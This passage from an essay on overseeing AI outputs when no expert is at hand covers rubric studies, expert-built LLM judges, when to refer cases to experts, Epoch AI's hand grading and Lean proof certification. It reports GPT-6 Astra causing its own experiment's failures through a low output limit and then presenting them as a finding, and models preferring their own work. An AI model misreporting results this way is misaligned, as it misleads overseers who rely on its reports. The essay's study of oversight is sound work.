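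Claim-by-claim checking can't catch omissions, because a missing warning is not a claim. A judge could instead list what a guideline requires and look for each item in the answer. But it would need to know which guideline applies and which items matter to this person, or it would mark down every short answer for leaving out something optional. DeLucia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenBioLLM-70B agreed with human annotators about missing content 89% of the time. In their own test, the same model did little better than guessing. The 89% is also raw agreement, which chance can inflate.

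A judge also can't work out what standard to apply just by looking up facts. In nine of the 30 mistakes that Findeis and colleagues examined on general tasks, their judge had chosen the wrong tool. It sometimes checked the facts in two replies when it should have preferred the one that refused an unsafe request. Similarly, in the Thai bar exam, the main LLM judges had noticed the missing provision and lacked only a rule for how many marks to deduct.

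Some standards are written down, such as the Japanese convention of telling people to call 119, and a judge can look those up as easily as any other fact. But the judge can't look up how much weight each consideration deserves in a particular case. A search can confirm that a drug relieves pain and that it can damage the kidneys, but the judge still has to decide whether a particular patient should take it.

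## Consulting experts, and what remains when no expert knows enough

A physician can weigh pain relief against kidney damage for a particular patient, but no organisation can afford to have physicians read every answer. In the limited hours available, experts can write rubrics, label a sample of outputs to correct or train a judge, help design the judge, or decide the cases that the judge refers to them.

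An hour of an expert's time covers more cases in some of these uses than in others. The rubrics and reference answers in *LexRubric* cost about $180 a task, but they can be reused to test any model on those tasks. A well-designed judge can be used across a whole field. An expert's ruling on a case settles only that case, but it doesn't depend on a judge applying the expert's knowledge correctly.

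### Writing the rubric

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much a human-written rubric helps in choosing the better of two answers. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about coding, science, safety and everyday matters, with the better answer in each pair already chosen by people. Nine annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request, without seeing the answers. On 100 of the pairs, people and a Gemini model then picked the better answer, using either the human rubric or one that Gemini had written.

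| Who picked the answer | With the human rubric | With Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Guessing would score 50%. The human rubric added 31 points when people applied it and 29 when Gemini did. Having a person apply the rubric instead of Gemini added only 7 to 9 points, which could be chance in a sample of 100. If experts have time for only one of the two jobs, they should write the rubric and let a model apply it.

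On the full set, seven models did 22 to 28 points better with the human rubrics than with their own. Five of the seven gained less than 5 points from using their own rubric instead of none. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four samples and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75% with just two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58% with its own full rubric.

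The models often missed what a request required. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries into MongoDB queries "to handle all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this. The model's rubric required particular software libraries instead, so the judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to cover every case. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic with an invented rate.

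The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, two of the models scored about 40%, which is below chance. The annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science and related fields, so the study doesn't show how a physician's rubric would compare with a model's. A model's rubric may include the textbook requirements for a medical answer but omit what a particular question needs.

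Even with human rubrics, the best judges reached only about 85%. In one coding task, the rubric required a complete piece of code that the user could paste into a program. The judge noted that one answer lacked this code but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. Experts can guard against this by marking which criteria are essential, so that an answer can't make up for missing one by doing well on others.

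### Labelling a sample

An organisation needs expert labels to measure a judge's bias, and if the judge is weaker than the system it judges, its verdicts can at most double the value of those labels. The organisation can also use labels to train the judge. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on records of several models discussing which of two answers was better, then specialised it for each new set of tests with 200 to 500 labelled examples. Its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench and by 1 to 2.5 points on three other sets.

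This is a small gain, but it required few labels. The labels came from existing datasets, and Qian and colleagues kept only the examples where the verdict from the panel of models matched the label. That removed every case in which a label could have corrected the panel. An expert's labels are most valuable where they contradict the models, so this experiment probably understates how much a few hundred expert labels could help.

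### Designing the judge

Experts can also explain how they reach their verdicts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI turns such explanations into a judge. Senior practitioners assess AI outputs in interviews and give their reasons. A small team looks for steps that recur across the interviews and writes them up as standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of outputs, and if they keep disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrites it. Engineers then adjust the judge until it agrees with the labels about as well as the experts agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

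The first test covered the sources that AI systems cite in answers about the news. The standards sort sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, and flag state-controlled outlets. Two experts who had not helped write the standards agreed well on the type of source (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83) and moderately on state control (0.69).

For comparison, two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each built a judge from a short description of the task and some examples, without expert standards or labels. The researchers had also used Claude Code for the judge built with experts.

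| Agreement with the experts | Claude Code with experts | Codex alone | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking sources (rank correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sources (rank correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average error in an answer's score, out of 100 | 12.8 | 27.6 | 28.9 |

A kappa of 0.03 is barely better than chance, but it understates how much the agent knew about sources. The experts counted a source as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or outside its area of competence, and nobody gave the agents this definition. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the agents not knowing a convention that someone could have explained in a few sentences.

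The agents also had only one round of revision and no labels, while engineers repeatedly adjusted the other judge against expert labels. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of the interviews from that of the labels or the extra work. It also doesn't support the paper's claim that repeated prompt engineering would not close the gap, because the agents revised only once.

Even the judge built with experts only loosely matched their rankings of whole answers, so it is better suited to finding a bad citation than to choosing between two answers. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different standards. A judge built this way is likely to reproduce its experts' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

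### Passing cases up

Consulting an expert about a case is worthwhile when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the expert's fee. If an expert's verdict costs $50 and is always right, and accepting a wrong answer does $5,000 of damage, the overseer should ask the expert about any answer it would otherwise accept with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. This is easy to calculate if the overseer knows how likely it is to be wrong, but an overseer who knows little about the subject may not recognise which cases are hard.

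In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, a rule to consult an expert whenever confidence fell below 95% would have sent the expert none of the 84 answers with the highest confidence in the combined vote, although about 16 of them were wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's confidence would have been no better a guide to when to consult an expert.

Disagreement is another possible signal for when to consult an expert. At Forum AI, a senior expert decides when two expert raters disagree, and a larger group votes on disputes that reflect a deeper difference of opinion. An organisation could similarly consult an expert when two LLM judges disagree, but models often make the same mistakes. The three leading LLM judges in the Thai bar study gave similar marks to the answers that divided the examiners, so a rule based on the judges' disagreement would probably not have sent those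 answers to an expert.

Which verdicts the experts review also matters. Suppose overseer B from the first section checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. B rejects 150 answers, 60 of them wrong, and accepts 850, 40 of them wrong. If experts review all the rejections, they recover the 90 right answers B rejected but miss the 40 wrong ones B accepted. If they instead read accepted answers at random, they would read about 21 for each wrong one they found. But if the fifth of acceptances that B is least confident about contains half the wrong ones, experts who read only that fifth would read eight or nine for each wrong one.

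An organisation can rely less on the overseer to notice when they need help by deciding in advance which cases go to an expert, such as every question about a child's medicine. Experts can also read a random sample of the answers that the overseer accepted. If they read 300 and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong, because an error rate of 1% would give no errors in 300 answers only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong requires reading about 3,000 answers and finding no errors, so random checks take a lot of expert time to rule out rare but dangerous mistakes.

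### Experts grading their own line of work

Experts who do a job every day can notice failures that a general test misses. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has its staff grade models by hand on tasks from their own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in October 2026, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

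In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader with little experience of such experiments might accept the finding, because the figure is real and the conclusion sounds plausible, but a researcher who runs them would suspect that the output limit had caused the failures.

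Epoch tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Similarly, in October Fable 5.1 was below GPT-6 Astra on the index but level with it in the hand grading.

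The tasks were few and came from one employer, so the 17-point difference could change considerably on another set. The staff's observations are more informative than the averages. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a model grader would probably have missed some of these weaknesses.

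Epoch's staff could see what was wrong because they still do the work better. They have already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

AI systems now prove mathematical results that no expert had managed to prove, and checking such a proof by reading it can take an expert. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* describes ten research-level problems for which proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, when an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem of Paul Erdős in May 2026, the company sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion to it.

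A proof checker such as Lean can take over most of this reading. A person or an AI system first writes the theorem in a formal language in which every term has an exact definition. The proof must then include enough detail for the checker to test each step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n, rewrite 2m + 2n as 2(m + n), and conclude that the sum is twice a whole number. The checker tests whether a rule, a definition or an earlier result permits each step, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

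A proof-checking program can work without any information about the subject because it tests only the form of each step, so a persuasive style can't help a faulty proof pass. The part that makes the final check is small and works the same way for number theory and fluid dynamics, so specialists can examine it once and everyone can use it. Scientific American noted, in writing about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, that certification in Lean all but guarantees correctness. The remaining risks include a bug in the checker and an added axiom that is false.

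Proof checking is therefore an extreme case where judging is easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues' limit on weak judges doesn't apply, because the checker is almost never wrong about whether a formal proof is valid, however hard the proof was to find. When it rejects a correct argument, the argument has usually left out a step, which the author can fill in.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a recent example. The hypothesis concerns the problem of finding out whether any combination of values makes a formula of true-or-false variables true. Trying every combination of n variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. According to the hypothesis, even the best method takes exponential time in the worst case, though that time may grow more slowly than 2ⁿ. The hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) states in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis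 is False*. OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October 2026, and Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) reports that the company made both the manuscript and the Lean proof public. Someone who can't follow the manuscript can run the Lean proof to confirm that the formal theorem is true.

### What people still have to check

The formal theorem might not match the intended claim. Suppose the intended claim was that one method solves every formula quickly, but the Lean statement had been that for every formula there is a method that solves it quickly. The Lean version is trivially true. The right answer for any single formula is either yes or no, so a program that only prints that word solves it instantly. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, but we would learn nothing about the hypothesis from it.

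Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked the statement the day after the announcement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the manuscript's main theorem. That limit is still below exponential, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. The Lean proof doesn't certify the stronger limit, which readers still have to check in the manuscript.

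The manuscript doesn't state how large an input must be before the algorithm that achieves the main theorem's limit does anything other than try every combination. Szeider also calculated this, and the input needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input, so the algorithm offers no speed-up in practice. People have to work out what the theorem implies, because the checker can establish only that it is true. A lay overseer who knew only that the proof had passed might wrongly conclude that hard scheduling problems had become easy.

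Checking a formal statement takes much less reading than checking a proof. noze describes a release of ten mathematical results that includes a file listing twelve formal theorems and the axioms behind each one. Someone checking the translation into Lean can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But those statements depend on definitions, and checking the definitions still takes an expert. Someone who doesn't know how computer scientists measure running time can't tell whether a formal definition captures it.

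A proof may pass the checker without anyone understanding it, including the people who submit it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, responded to this problem in its experimental rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules limit each author to five submissions and require an author of every paper to explain the work in a video. The video is evidence that somebody understands the argument, but it doesn't test whether the argument is correct, so it complements a proof checker rather than replacing it.

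Experts can come to understand a proof quickly once it exists. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement. They evidently learned enough from the first proof to improve it, even though they had been unable to find it themselves.

Outside mathematics, the hardest part is often stating what to prove. A program can prove that a dose is below a stated limit for a given level of kidney function, but not that the limit is right, that the laboratory measured the kidney function correctly, or that the patient would accept the side effects. Epoch's staff would have a similar problem with a cluttered chart, because nobody has formally defined what makes a chart communicate well.

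If no expert can judge an answer and nobody can state it formally, the only test left is to try it. A chemist can run a proposed synthesis and see what it produces. A new treatment is tested in a clinical trial, where patients take the risk before anyone knows whether the answer was right.
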